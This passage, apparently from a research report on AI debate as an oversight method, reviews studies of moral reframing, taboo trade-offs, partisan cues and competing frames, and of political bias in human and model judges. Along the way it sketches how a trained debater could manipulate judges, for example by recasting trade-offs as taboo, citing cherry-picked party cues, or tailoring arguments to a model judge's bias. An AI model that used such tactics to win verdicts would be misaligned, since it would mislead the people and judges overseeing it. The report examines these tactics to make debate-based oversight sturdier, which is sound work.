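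In conversation, a persuader can also ask what someone values instead of guessing from her party. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla, Levine and Broockman, 2022) reports a field experiment in which canvassers did this while talking to people about abortion. KFF Health News describes the method, which Planned Parenthood has used in Maine. Canvassers listen for the values a voter emphasises and then work them into a personal story. According to Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla's summary, the conversations in the experiment made people more favourable to abortion. This is better evidence about persuasion in ordinary life than an online survey can give. But canvassers who use this method also listen without judgement and talk about their own experiences, which Kalla considers crucial, so the appeal to values may not explain the whole effect.

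### Failed replications and mismatched appeals

Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, tried to reproduce the environmental result in a preregistered study. They had 705 Americans read a short plea to recycle, drive less and save energy, either in a plain version or with added phrases about loyalty, authority or purity, the three "binding" foundations that conservatives stress more than liberals do. None of the added phrases significantly narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives in their intentions to conserve or their interest in learning more.

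The result does not rule out an effect. Among readers of the plain version, intentions to conserve fell by 0.15 points with each step to the right on a seven-point political scale. The confidence interval for the loyalty phrases' effect on this slope runs from −0.08 to 0.14, so the phrases could have widened the political gap by half or nearly closed it. The purity phrases could have closed about half of it at most. Kim and colleagues also used a few sentences, whereas Feinberg and Willer used a longer text with photographs in 2013. Kim and colleagues concluded that moral wording alone may not be enough. They also cite a successful replication of the purity result in Turkey and an unpublished failure to reproduce a related one.

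Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla list several other studies in which reframing did not work as expected, including one by Peterson and Simonovits (2017). Feinberg and Willer's (2019) review of the field suggests that some of the failures may be due to how the researchers wrote their messages. That may well be true, but the same could be said of any message that fails. The explanation is more troubling for a trained debater, because training would remove the badly written messages.

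A debater that misjudges a person's values may do worse than one that ignores them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, psychologists compared moral arguments for wearing a face mask with a non-moral one. Among fairly liberal readers, moral arguments that matched their values worked, and those that did not generally backfired. Conservatives responded to all the messages in much the same way. Backfiring could exaggerate the benefit of matching in experiments that compare a matched message only with a mismatched one, as Voelkel and Feinberg did. It does not explain the result on same-sex marriage, because conservatives who read the loyalty article were also more supportive than those who read a history of skiing, and those who read the fairness article were no more opposed than the skiing group.

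Conservatives also appear to respond to more than the binding values. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) report two surveys from 2018, run about a week apart, in which people gave their views on nine issues on a scale from −100 to 100. The second survey showed most participants a short argument for each position. The final sample was 375 people who had answered both. Compared with conservatives who saw no argument, those who read arguments from loyalty, authority or purity moved 8 points towards the position, and those who read arguments from care or fairness moved 9. Liberals moved 9 points in response to care and fairness and did not move significantly in response to the other values.

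Jansson and Strimling found that people's answers to a moral foundations questionnaire predicted which arguments would persuade them, and that political ideology added nothing significant beyond these answers. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues found something similar in three experiments on climate change with 3,455 participants. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion, and messages that matched a person's actual top value worked modestly better. A debater given only the judge's party could therefore do fairly well by appealing to care, but it would need information about the individual judge to do better.

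### Moral appeals that harden opinions

Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, examined how people held their opinions after an appeal, as well as which way those opinions moved. In three experiments, with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 Americans, they described either a crime-surveillance technology or a hiring algorithm. Some participants then read moral objections, such as that the technology was harmful or biased. Others read that it was expensive and inefficient, and a control group read only the neutral description.

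Moral objections and objections about cost lowered support by similar amounts, between 0.42 and 0.78 standard deviations. But people who read the moral objections also came to see their opinion as more a matter of right and wrong, by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations, while those who read about cost came to see it slightly less that way. In the third experiment, readers of the moral objections also conceded a little less to an opponent in a bargaining game with real payoffs.

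This is closer to reshaping a value than to exploiting one, because the reader gains a new conviction. That conviction could also affect the rest of a debate. Kodapanakkal and colleagues cite earlier work in which practical arguments persuaded people whose opinions had no moral basis but failed with people whose opinions did. If a debater opens by making the car ban a question of right and wrong, the judge may give less weight to the trade figures its opponent presents next, however good they are. But Kodapanakkal and colleagues measured convictions immediately after people read the objections, so the change may fade within days.

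### Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods. Tetlock and colleagues (2000) call the exchange of a sacred value for an ordinary one a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two sacred values a tragic trade-off. In one of their scenarios, a hospital administrator must choose between paying for an operation that will save a child and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he chose to save the child. When he had to choose between the lives of two children, they thought better of him for deciding slowly.

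Ginges and colleagues (2007) found that Israelis and Palestinians who held a disputed issue sacred opposed a proposed compromise more strongly when the researchers added a material offer to it. A symbolic concession from the other side weakened their opposition.

How people talk about an issue can also make it seem more or less sacred. Feinberg and Willer report that Marietta (2008) found sacred language led people to reason in absolutes and take more extreme positions. Kodapanakkal and colleagues point out that this experiment had too few participants. It also had no control group, so the sacred language may have hardened people's views, or the practical language it was compared with may have softened them.

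Nobody has tested these effects in an AI debate, but a debater could easily use them. Suppose the ban would cost the shops around the square 3% of their takings and prevent a few asthma attacks a year. This is an ordinary trade-off, like the one a city makes when it sets a speed limit. The debater arguing for the ban can recast it as a taboo one by saying that its opponent wants to sell children's breath for shopkeepers' profits. The judge may then feel that even considering the takings is shameful. If the opponent goes through the figures, it will seem to be haggling over children, and if it proposes that the shops pay for inhalers instead, it may make the judge even angrier.

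The opponent would do better to appeal to a sacred value on its own side, for example by saying that some frail residents can reach their doctor only by car, so the city has to choose between its children and its old people. If Tetlock and colleagues' findings carry over, the judge can then think the matter through without feeling ashamed, which is an improvement if the claim about the residents is true. But neither debater is now addressing how large the effects are, so the judge may believe that she is choosing between the young and the old when the real choice is between a few asthma attacks and a few longer journeys. The two appeals might therefore shrink the merit gap as well as cancel each other, whereas in the logistic model they only cancel.

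Recasting a trade-off in this way can be legitimate. Someone may decide after long reflection that no benefit would justify moving a war memorial, and a debater that reminds her of this gives her a good reason. It helps to ask whether she accepts the same trade-off elsewhere. A judge who accepts a speed limit that allows some deaths already trades safety for convenience, and if she refuses to do so in the square, she should be able to explain why the square is different.

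### Moral outrage and sharing

Outrage might also win a debate without improving the argument, but much of the evidence about its power comes from social media and measures sharing rather than persuasion. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) combined 27 studies from five laboratories, with a total sample of about 4.8 million. They counted the words in each message that express emotion about right and wrong, including but not limited to words of outrage. Each additional word of this kind was associated with 12% more sharing (confidence interval 6% to 19%). The effect multiplies, so three such words would be associated with about 40% more. The estimate has fallen over time, from 20% in the original 2017 study to 15% in Brady and colleagues' large replication and 12% across all the studies.

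These figures do not show that moral emotion changes minds. People often share a message because they already agree with it, and some share one to mock it. An angry post can spread widely on one side without persuading anyone on the other. Writers may also use more emotional words on subjects that would have spread anyway. A debater only has to persuade the judge, and anger may put that judge off.

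Kodapanakkal and colleagues' experiments are more relevant because they measured emotion and persuasion in the same people. The moral objections made readers angrier and more disgusted than the neutral description did, while the objections about cost did not. Yet the two kinds of objection were about equally persuasive. Readers' anger and disgust were associated with firmer convictions, but not with more persuasion.

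### From survey respondents to judges

A rough conversion puts some of these results on the scale of the logistic model. In Jansson and Strimling's experiment, a well-matched argument moved people about 9 points, and the standard deviation on a single issue was 48. Dividing 9 by 48 and multiplying by 1.8, as for the framing effects, gives an appeal worth about 0.34. In an otherwise even debate, that would raise a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 58%. The same calculation for the message about Trump's disloyalty gives 0.95 and a 72% chance, although that estimate depends on 85 people and on a comparison with a mismatched attack. Both 0.34 and 0.95 are well below the 1.5 used for the invented appeal.

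The conversion assumes that a judge's verdict follows her opinion of the policy. In debate, she is supposed to say who argued better, and a conscientious judge can favour the car ban and still vote for the debater who opposed it. She also has more time and responsibility than a survey respondent. In the health-care experiment, Feinberg and Willer kept people who spent as little as 20 seconds on an article of about 350 words. Opinions formed this quickly may have little influence on what people do. *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, a study of attitudes to refugees, reports that appeals to care and fairness made people more willing to vote for a candidate who supported refugees but did not change how they behaved towards refugees. However, Feinberg and Willer cite an experiment on recycling in which the effects of matched moral messages lasted 14 weeks.

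Other differences suggest that survey experiments understate what a debater could do. The messages were short, and most addressed a whole political camp instead of one person. The respondents also read only one side. An opponent might have pointed out that the health-care article relied on disgust, or answered it with a disgusting story of its own.

None of these experimenters checked whether the people they persuaded would have stood by their new opinion on reflection. They could have told readers of the infection article that its author chose that theme because conservatives respond to it, and then asked again for their opinion of the Affordable Care Act. If support had fallen back to the level the fairness article produced, the infection article had exploited its readers' values. If support had held, the readers may have had a reason they endorsed, or they may have disliked admitting they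 had been manipulated.

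## Survey experiments on political identity and party cues

A judge's politics can affect her verdict even when neither debater appeals to her values, because she may read the evidence in a way that suits her side. Psychologists have tested this by giving people of opposing politics the same numbers, video or legal problem and comparing their conclusions. Other experiments add a party cue and measure how far people's opinions move towards the party's position.

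### Identity-protective cognition

Identity-protective cognition is the hypothesis that people assess evidence so as to stay in good standing with their group. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue that a person can have more to lose by disagreeing with her group than by being wrong. One resident's opinion about whether a car ban hurts shops will hardly affect what the council does, so a mistake does her almost no harm. But if opposition to the ban has become a sign of loyalty to her party, she could lose friends by saying that the shops did fine. It may therefore be rational for her to believe what her side believes, even though a city full of such residents will make bad decisions. Kahan and colleagues think this happens with very few facts. Nobody's standing depends on their view of whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections,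 for example.

A debate judge still has little reason to get her verdict right, because a single verdict among thousands has little effect. But if nobody sees her verdict, she can't lose friends over it, and any bias that remains must come from habit or from how she wants to see herself.

To test the hypothesis, Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented experiment. Some participants read about a new cream for skin rashes:

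| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who did not, but the large number in the top left corner can make the cream look effective. Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Its columns showed how many cities had a fall in crime and how many had a rise. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, so the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime in one version and increased it in the other.

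Overall, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. On the skin cream problem, people who scored well on a test of numeracy (skill and care with numbers) did better, and politics made no meaningful difference. On the gun ban problem, people did better when the correct answer suited their politics. This advantage was 25 percentage points among those who had answered three of the nine numeracy questions correctly, and 45 points among those who had answered seven correctly.

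Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people do the harder calculation only when the quick answer goes against their political side. Otherwise they accept the quick answer, as less numerate people do. If they are right, choosing more numerate judges for AI debates would make partisan bias worse.

### Replications with larger samples

Later studies mostly failed to find that numeracy increases the bias. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with about 3,000 people and an analysis plan fixed in advance. Participants again gave answers that suited their politics, but this bias did not generally increase with numeracy.

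Kahan and Peters had objected that the samples in earlier failed replications did not represent typical Americans. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after one of the original authors confirmed it was suitable. They used the same numbers for five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate participants were more accurate whether or not the answer suited them, and the political gap was the same size at every level of numeracy. Stagnaro and colleagues list one independent team that reproduced the original finding, six that failed to, and three, including Persson's,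 that had mixed results.

Even the political gap does not appear on every topic. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Public disagreement between the parties over a fact is therefore a poor guide to whether partisans will misread a table about it.

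Choosing numerate judges therefore looks safe, but it would not reduce their bias. The bias is fairly small in these experiments. If people would otherwise be right half the time, a 9.3-point gap between the two sides means that each side shifts by less than five points. In the logistic model, that shift corresponds to an identity appeal of about 0.19, compared with 1.5 in the invented example. But nobody was trying to exploit these participants, as a trained debater would.

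An opponent could also help a judge who misreads a table. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, showed 1,000 people the same data either in a table or on two lines of equal length, each divided into a green part and a red part. Accuracy was 75% higher with the lines, whatever the participants' politics. In Kahan and colleagues' experiment, people had to work out for themselves which numbers in the table to compare. In a debate, the side that the correct reading favours has a strong reason to show the judge the data as lines.

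### The prior-belief objection

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, argue that experiments like Kahan's cannot easily separate group loyalty from prior belief. Democrats and Republicans differ both in their loyalties and in what they already think gun laws do. A person with no wish to please her party may still doubt evidence that contradicts much of what she has read.

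For example, suppose a study reports that shops around the square took less money after the car ban. Before reading it, Anna thought there was an 80% chance that takings had fallen, while Ben thought there was a 20% chance. Both think the study is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If it is sound, it reports the truth, and if it is unsound, its result is a coin toss. The study would therefore report a fall with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if takings did fall, and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they did not. Bayes' rule gives Anna's new belief:

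P(takings fell | report) = (0.8 × 0.75) / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) ≈ 0.92

The same calculation takes Ben from 20% to 43%. They also come to disagree about whether the study is sound. Anna now puts the chance at 62%, because the study reported what she expected a sound study to report, while Ben puts it at 29%. Both followed the same rule, neither had any loyalty to protect, and both moved towards the study's conclusion, yet an observer might accuse Ben of dismissing a study he dislikes and Anna of trusting it too easily.

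This example does not quite fit Kahan's experiment, in which participants had to say what the table showed, not whether they believed it. Prior beliefs shouldn't change the arithmetic, but they can affect whether someone checks it. People with limited time sensibly recheck results that surprise them. Kahan and colleagues found a sign of this in their data. People of average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when the table showed that the gun ban increased crime, perhaps because many people of all politics expected the ban to fail. Yu and Opfer's results also fit the objection. Numeracy increased the bias when they grouped people by their earlier opinion of gun control, but not when they grouped them by political identity.

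However, prior beliefs do not seem to fully explain the effect of political identity. When Stagnaro and colleagues took participants' prior beliefs into account, the effect fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand also found that some effect of identity remained in their studies. A few survey questions cannot capture everything a person believes about gun laws, so part of the remaining effect may come from unmeasured prior beliefs. But adjusting for prior beliefs could also understate the effect of identity, since those beliefs may themselves come from years of reading the news in a way that suits one's party.

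The two explanations imply different remedies. If Ben doubts the study because of his prior beliefs, more evidence will persuade him. A second independent study of the same kind with the same result would raise his credence from 43% to 69%. If he doubts it because he wants to stay in good standing with his party, he will probably find fault with the second study too, and keeping his verdict secret might help more.

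### Jurors and professional judges

Judging a debate involves much more than reading a table. In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues used a task closer to it, asking 202 American adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit over whether the police had been right to break up a demonstration. They all watched the same video, but half believed the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside a clinic, while the other half believed they were protesting against the military's ban on openly gay soldiers outside a campus recruitment centre.

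The jurors had to decide whether the demonstrators had merely expressed their views or had blocked and threatened people. Jurors with opposing cultural values disagreed sharply about what the same demonstrators had done, and jurors with similar values disagreed if they believed the protest was for different causes. Prior beliefs may again explain part of this, because someone who thinks that anti-abortion protesters often block doors may see a blocked door in unclear footage.

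This is a problem for recursive debate, which relies on reducing disputes to small questions. Whether the demonstrators blocked the door is a small factual question, but people still answered it along political lines. A table of a shop's takings is less open to political interpretation than a video.

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, then tested whether legal training and experience protect against this bias. They gave problems of statutory interpretation to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In one problem, people had left water containers in a desert nature reserve, and participants decided whether this was legally littering. Some participants read that the water was for undocumented immigrants, and others that it belonged to workers building a border fence.

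The public's answers varied with their cultural values, and the law students' answers did so only slightly less. The values of the judges and lawyers had no detectable influence on their answers, although the judges were as divided as the public on climate change and marijuana legalisation. Professional judgement seems to have kept their values from influencing their legal reasoning, without making them less partisan in general.

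The experiment does not settle whether developers should hire professionals to judge debates. The law students had already learned a good deal of law and still showed the bias, which suggests that protection against it comes with years of practice. The protection could also come partly from selection, if people who cannot set aside their politics tend to leave the profession. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because participants were not randomly assigned to become lawyers.

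The protection may also depend on the kind of question. Lawyers share methods for interpreting statutes, and colleagues and higher courts tell them when they have misapplied those methods. The methods could help them decide whether a car ban is lawful, but not whether quiet streets matter more than the freedom to drive. A retired appeal judge might therefore be excellent at judging a debate about the ban's legality but as partisan as most people when the debate is about values. Developers could try to create a similar profession for debate, with shared standards, practice cases and regular criticism, but this would be hardest for questions on which experts have no agreed way to recognise a mistake.

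### How party cues affect opinions

A party cue tells participants which answer suits their side. In the experiments above, they had to work this out for themselves. Cohen (2003), in *Party over Policy*, asked liberal and conservative students to evaluate a welfare programme that was either very generous or very strict. Without a cue, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When the students read that their own party supported the programme and the other party opposed it, they tended to favour it whichever version they had read. They also believed that the programme's content had persuaded them, and that the cue would influence other people more than themselves. A judge may therefore give a sincere but mistaken account of her reasons.

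*Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) found a weaker effect of party cues. Participants read fairly detailed descriptions of proposed changes to health care for poor people, with or without the positions of party politicians. Their opinions depended at least as much on the content of the proposals as on the cues, and the cues did not seem to stop them from thinking about the content. Bullock warned that citizens rarely have so much information. Debate judges usually do, so his result may apply better to them than to most voters.

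Donald Trump had voiced both liberal and conservative positions on several issues, so Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could truthfully tell some Republicans that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. On average, Republicans moved toward the position they were told he held. The effect was largest among those who knew less about politics, identified strongly as Republicans or approved of Trump.

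The largest of these experiments compared cues directly with arguments. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) recruited 4,531 Americans and tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants read a message, some learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position, and some received both. The cues often changed opinions more than the messages did, but the messages were about as persuasive with an opposing cue as without one.

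The logistic model makes the same assumption. When the party cue against debater A is worth 1.5, a merit gap of 1 in A's favor more than doubles A's chance of winning, from 18% to 38%. If Cohen's students are typical, the better argument would make almost no difference once the judge knows her party's position. The 2023 study deserves more weight because it covered many more people and issues. But it measured opinions after single messages, so the next step is to show people two opposing appeals.

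How partisan an issue seems may also matter. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, summarise a study by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in which people read arguments of varying strength about oil drilling or about a bill on immigrants who had arrived as children. Participants moved towards their party's position and rated its arguments as stronger, but only if they had read that the parties were polarised on the issue. A debater with a weak argument but a favourable party cue therefore has an incentive to describe the car ban as a partisan fight, even if most councillors have barely discussed it.

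Asking judges to explain their verdicts is a common precaution, but another study that Pate and colleagues summarise suggests that it may do little by itself. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014) told some people that they would have to justify their opinion of an energy law, and their opinions did not change. Others, who were told that they would have to justify their party affiliation, agreed more with their party.

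A political label can also apply to the AI system instead of the policy. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had read that it was biased against their party, and that this effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. When one model plays both sides, suspicion of bias should weaken both debaters about equally. If two companies' models debate each other, either could gain by calling its rival partisan.

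### When following a cue is reasonable

A judge can be rational in following her party's leader. Suppose the conservative leader on the council has supported 80% of the past policies that she would favour on reflection, and 20% of those she would not. If she knows nothing else about the car ban and thinks it equally likely to be good or bad, his support should raise her confidence that it is good from 50% to 80%. A leader who opposes whatever the other party proposes would support good and bad policies equally often, so his opinion should not change her confidence.

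Barber and Pope's result does not prove that the Republicans were unreasonable either. A patient may take whichever of two drugs her doctor recommends because she trusts him to know more than she does. Following a party leader is a similarly sensible way to save time if the leader shares the voter's aims and has studied the question. The cue replaces the argument when the voter would follow the leader even after learning that he had not read the proposal, or when she stops listening to evidence that he never considered.

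This shortcut is less useful in a debate than in an election, because a judge has just heard two cases, while a voter may have only the cue. The leader's opinion can still be some evidence, since he may know facts that neither debater mentioned, but a debater could usually give the judge those facts directly. If the leader supports the ban because of a published traffic forecast, the debater should cite the forecast and let the judge assess it. The debater may have to cite the leader if the forecast is confidential.

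Debaters also choose which cues to mention. If 30 conservative councillors have taken a position on the ban and only two support it, a debater can truthfully name one of the two. The judge will probably take this as a sign of what her party thinks, even though the debater searched for an exception. The opponent can correct this by giving the full count, but that would keep the judge's attention on her party instead of the ban's effects on the streets.

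### Political labels and model judges

Political labels can change how language models judge a text. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) gave four models 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos, such as a promise of a "modern and objective immigration policy". The models rated each statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration, first without a party name and then with the names of four parties in turn. Adding the name of the Greens made a positive rating 13.9 points more likely, and adding the name of the far-right Freedom Party made it 15.9 points less likely.

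Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2018) had earlier given the same statements to human coders, whose ratings were affected only by the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party. The models' ratings were also affected by the names of the two centrist parties. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers analysed the models' ratings in the same way as the human ones, the Greens' name increased positive ratings by 46 points for the models and 22 for the human coders.

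Some of this is reasonable, since "modern" probably means something different in a Green manifesto than in a Freedom Party one. The task was also to interpret a statement rather than decide who had argued better, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Recent tests of model judges use many other kinds of label. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) has a judge choose between two answers with irrelevant labels, including the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education, but not party. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that many models scored work higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, regardless of who had produced it.

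In a similar experiment, *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that model judges preferred answers labeled "new (2025)" to answers labeled "old (1950)", but never mentioned the labels when they justified their verdicts. Cohen's students likewise left an influence out of their reasons. Developers who read a judge's explanations could therefore miss a political bias, and would do better to swap the labels and see whether the verdict changes.

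The most relevant recent evidence concerns political leanings that a judge can infer from the arguments. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) showed four open models 5,376 debates between people on Debate.org. When a model read both sides, it preferred the left-wing participant in 61% of comparisons that included one, and the right-wing participant in 33%. Human voters on the site had divided their votes more evenly across the political spectrum, though left-wing participants may still have argued better. The models preferred the participant the voters had chosen only 57% of the time.

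Elbouanani and colleagues also generated debates on 62 propositions from an online political quiz to separate a speaker's politics from the position she was defending. For example, a left-wing speaker might oppose a tax increase because it would burden workers, while a right-wing speaker opposed it as state overreach. After adjusting for the position and other differences, the models were 13.6 points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing speaker than from a right-wing one. Even for conservative positions, they accepted 37% of arguments from left-wing speakers and 11% from speakers on the radical right. Human checkers looked for differences in quality between the arguments, but small ones could remain.

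The models thus responded to something like moral reframing. A debater training against one of these judges could learn to defend every position, including conservative ones, with left-wing reasons. It would not need information about individual judges, because the same model would judge every debate. These four models are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so a newer judge may not have a bias of the same size.

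The direction of the bias also depends on the judge's training. Elbouanani and colleagues trained copies of one model on political articles from Wikipedia, and others on matching articles from Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia. After training on Wikipedia, the model was 13.1 points more likely to accept arguments from left-wing speakers than from right-wing ones. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points less likely. For a larger model, the difference was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and almost zero with Grokipedia. A judge that accepts both sides equally often is not necessarily accepting the better arguments.

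Developers also cannot assume that a model judge makes the same political errors as a person. Pate and colleagues gave ten models the materials from four studies of human partisans, including those on oil drilling and the energy law. No model's answers followed the human pattern closely, even when the researchers told some models to answer as people with particular demographic traits. The researchers dropped seven of the ten models from at least one study because they declined to answer too often. The models' opinions also matched their ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did. A debate that works well with a model judge may therefore reward partisan appeals when a person judges it, or the reverse.

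## Experiments that show people two opposing appeals

A debate judge hears a reply to most of what each debater says, but most participants in the experiments on moral appeals and party cues heard only one side. In the logistic model, two opposing identity appeals of equal strength cancel, so the judge's decision depends on the merits. Political scientists have tested something similar by giving people opposing arguments about the same policy.

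### Competing frames

Most of these experiments use emphasis frames, which draw attention to one consideration among several. For example, a speaker can describe a hate group's rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety. These frames raise different concerns, whereas the two descriptions of the disease programme contained the same information. As Druckman (2001) points out, someone who supports the rally under one frame and opposes it under the other may simply have decided that safety matters more.

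Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, asked survey respondents whether they would allow such a rally. When the question mentioned the importance of free speech, 85% said yes, and when it mentioned the risk of violence, 45% did. The two frames are 1.9 apart on the logistic model's scale, more than the invented appeal of 1.5. Other respondents heard both considerations in one question, and their answers followed their broader political principles more closely than did those of respondents who heard only one. The same happened in a second experiment, on government spending for the poor, where one frame stressed the chance to get ahead and the other stressed higher taxes.

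*Competing issue frames and attitude consistency*, a 2010 dissertation, reaches a similar conclusion from survey data. When people hear both sides of a campaign about equally, they connect policies more closely with their underlying principles. This evidence is weaker because nobody assigned the campaigns at random, but it concerns real elections rather than a single survey question.

Sniderman and Theriault's frames were about equally persuasive. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, also tested opposing arguments of unequal strength. They gave adults and students arguments about a plan to limit urban growth, and classed each argument as strong or weak based on how convincing other people had found it. The strong arguments were that the plan would preserve open space (for) and that it would raise the cost of housing (against). The weak ones were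 that it would build stronger communities (for) and that voters could not understand the rules (against). Two strong arguments on opposite sides largely offset each other, and a strong argument outweighed a weak one even when participants read the weak one twice.

Druckman found the same in a 2010 experiment on a publicly funded casino. A single mention of the economic benefits moved opinion by 41%, even though participants also read several weak moral objections. A debater therefore gains little by repeating a weak appeal to the judge's loyalty, and its opponent doesn't need to answer each repetition.

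But "strong" in these experiments means only that people in a pretest found the argument effective. Their ratings combine the two terms of the logistic model, since a reader may find an argument effective because it is sound or because it flatters her. Even an appeal to disgust could count as strong. Chong and Druckman's result is reassuring about the effects of repetition, but it does not show that sounder arguments win.

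The order of the arguments can also matter. When people received opposing messages over time, the last one had the most influence, but when they could look for information themselves, the first one did. Chong and Druckman (2011) found that the best timing for a reply depends on the audience. Two equally strong appeals may therefore not cancel out in a long debate, especially if the judge can ask questions and looks for support for whatever she heard first. Developers can at least run each debate in both orders and compare the verdicts.

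### Party labels against frames and arguments

Some political scientists have suggested that party competition protects people from framing, because voters can go by which party supports each policy and ignore the wording. Druckman tested this on students with the disease problem. In some versions he replaced the neutral names of the two programmes with "the Democrats' Program" and "the Republicans' Program". The table shows how many students chose the programme with the certain outcome.

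| Label on the certain programme | Described by lives saved | Described by deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 68% | 24% | 44 points |
| Student's own party | 74% | 59% | 15 points |
| Opposing party | 29% | 18% | 11 points |

The party labels reduced the effect of the wording by about two thirds or more, but had a large effect of their own. Among students who read about lives saved, support was 45 points higher when the label named their own party than when it named the other one, a difference as large as the original framing effect. Druckman asks whether one form of incompetence had replaced another. He notes that a party label may carry relevant information, unlike the choice between two equivalent descriptions. That is true of real policies, but the students knew nothing about why either party would favour its programme.

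These percentages also give the size of a real party label's effect. When the label and the wording pointed in opposite directions, adding the label moved the students' choices by 1.5 to 1.6 on the logistic scale, almost exactly the strength of the invented appeal. When both pointed the same way, it moved them by only 0.3 to 0.4. The disease was imaginary and the students had no arguments to consider, so a party label should have a smaller effect in a full debate.

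In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) compared the effects of party cues and arguments. In the spring of 2011 they gave 646 American Democrats and Republicans one argument for and one against offshore oil drilling, then did the same for the DREAM Act, a bill to give some undocumented immigrants a path to citizenship. A pretest with 138 other people had identified strong and weak arguments on each side. The strong argument for drilling was that it would lower petrol prices and create jobs, and the weak argument against it was that regulators were already overwhelmed.

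One group read only the arguments. A second group also read that Republicans in Congress tended to favour drilling and Democrats to oppose it, but that the parties were not far apart and had members on both sides. A third group read the same party positions but was told that the parties were far apart and mostly united. A control group gave its opinion without reading anything.

Without party labels, the results followed the same pattern as in the earlier experiments. Two strong arguments left opinion roughly where it was in the control group, and a strong argument beat a weak one among members of both parties. The strong argument for drilling, paired with the weak argument against it, raised Democrats' support by nearly 19%. The same pair raised their support by 15% when they knew that their party opposed drilling but the parties were not far apart, and lowered it by nearly 13% when they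 read that the parties were polarised.

Republicans showed the same reversal when the stronger argument came from the Democrats, and the results for the DREAM Act were similar. People in the polarised groups also rated their own party's argument as more effective, even when members of both parties had rated it as weaker without party labels. They considered their opinions 12% to 18% more important to them than people in the control group did. A judge's confidence is therefore a poor guide to the quality of her verdict, and developers who gave more weight to confident verdicts could reward partisan ones.

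Each side in this experiment had a party cue, but the cues did not cancel. They pulled Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so they might cancel in the average opinion of an evenly divided public. A single judge, however, belongs to only one party, and her party's support for a position and the other party's opposition to it both push her toward the same verdict. Cancelling the cues would take a panel of judges from both parties, and the independents or weak partisans on that panel might then decide every case.

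These results are less reliable than their consistency makes them seem. The 646 participants were split into 13 groups of about 50, with about 25 from each party, so the 28-point swing among Democrats comes from comparing two groups of about 25 people. The results for the two policies are also not independent, because the same people answered both questions and stayed in the same condition. The arguments were only a sentence or two long, so loyal partisans had little persuasive content to resist.

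In the larger experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), messages were about as persuasive with an opposing party cue as without one, which makes it unlikely that partisans usually ignore arguments from the other side. Both results could still be right, because Tappin and colleagues did not tell people that the parties were polarised, and the opposing cue came without an argument. A rival argument may give loyal partisans an excuse to stay with their party. Druckman and colleagues also could not tell whether their participants had reinterpreted the arguments or had followed their party and then rated its argument highly.

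### When competition informs the listener

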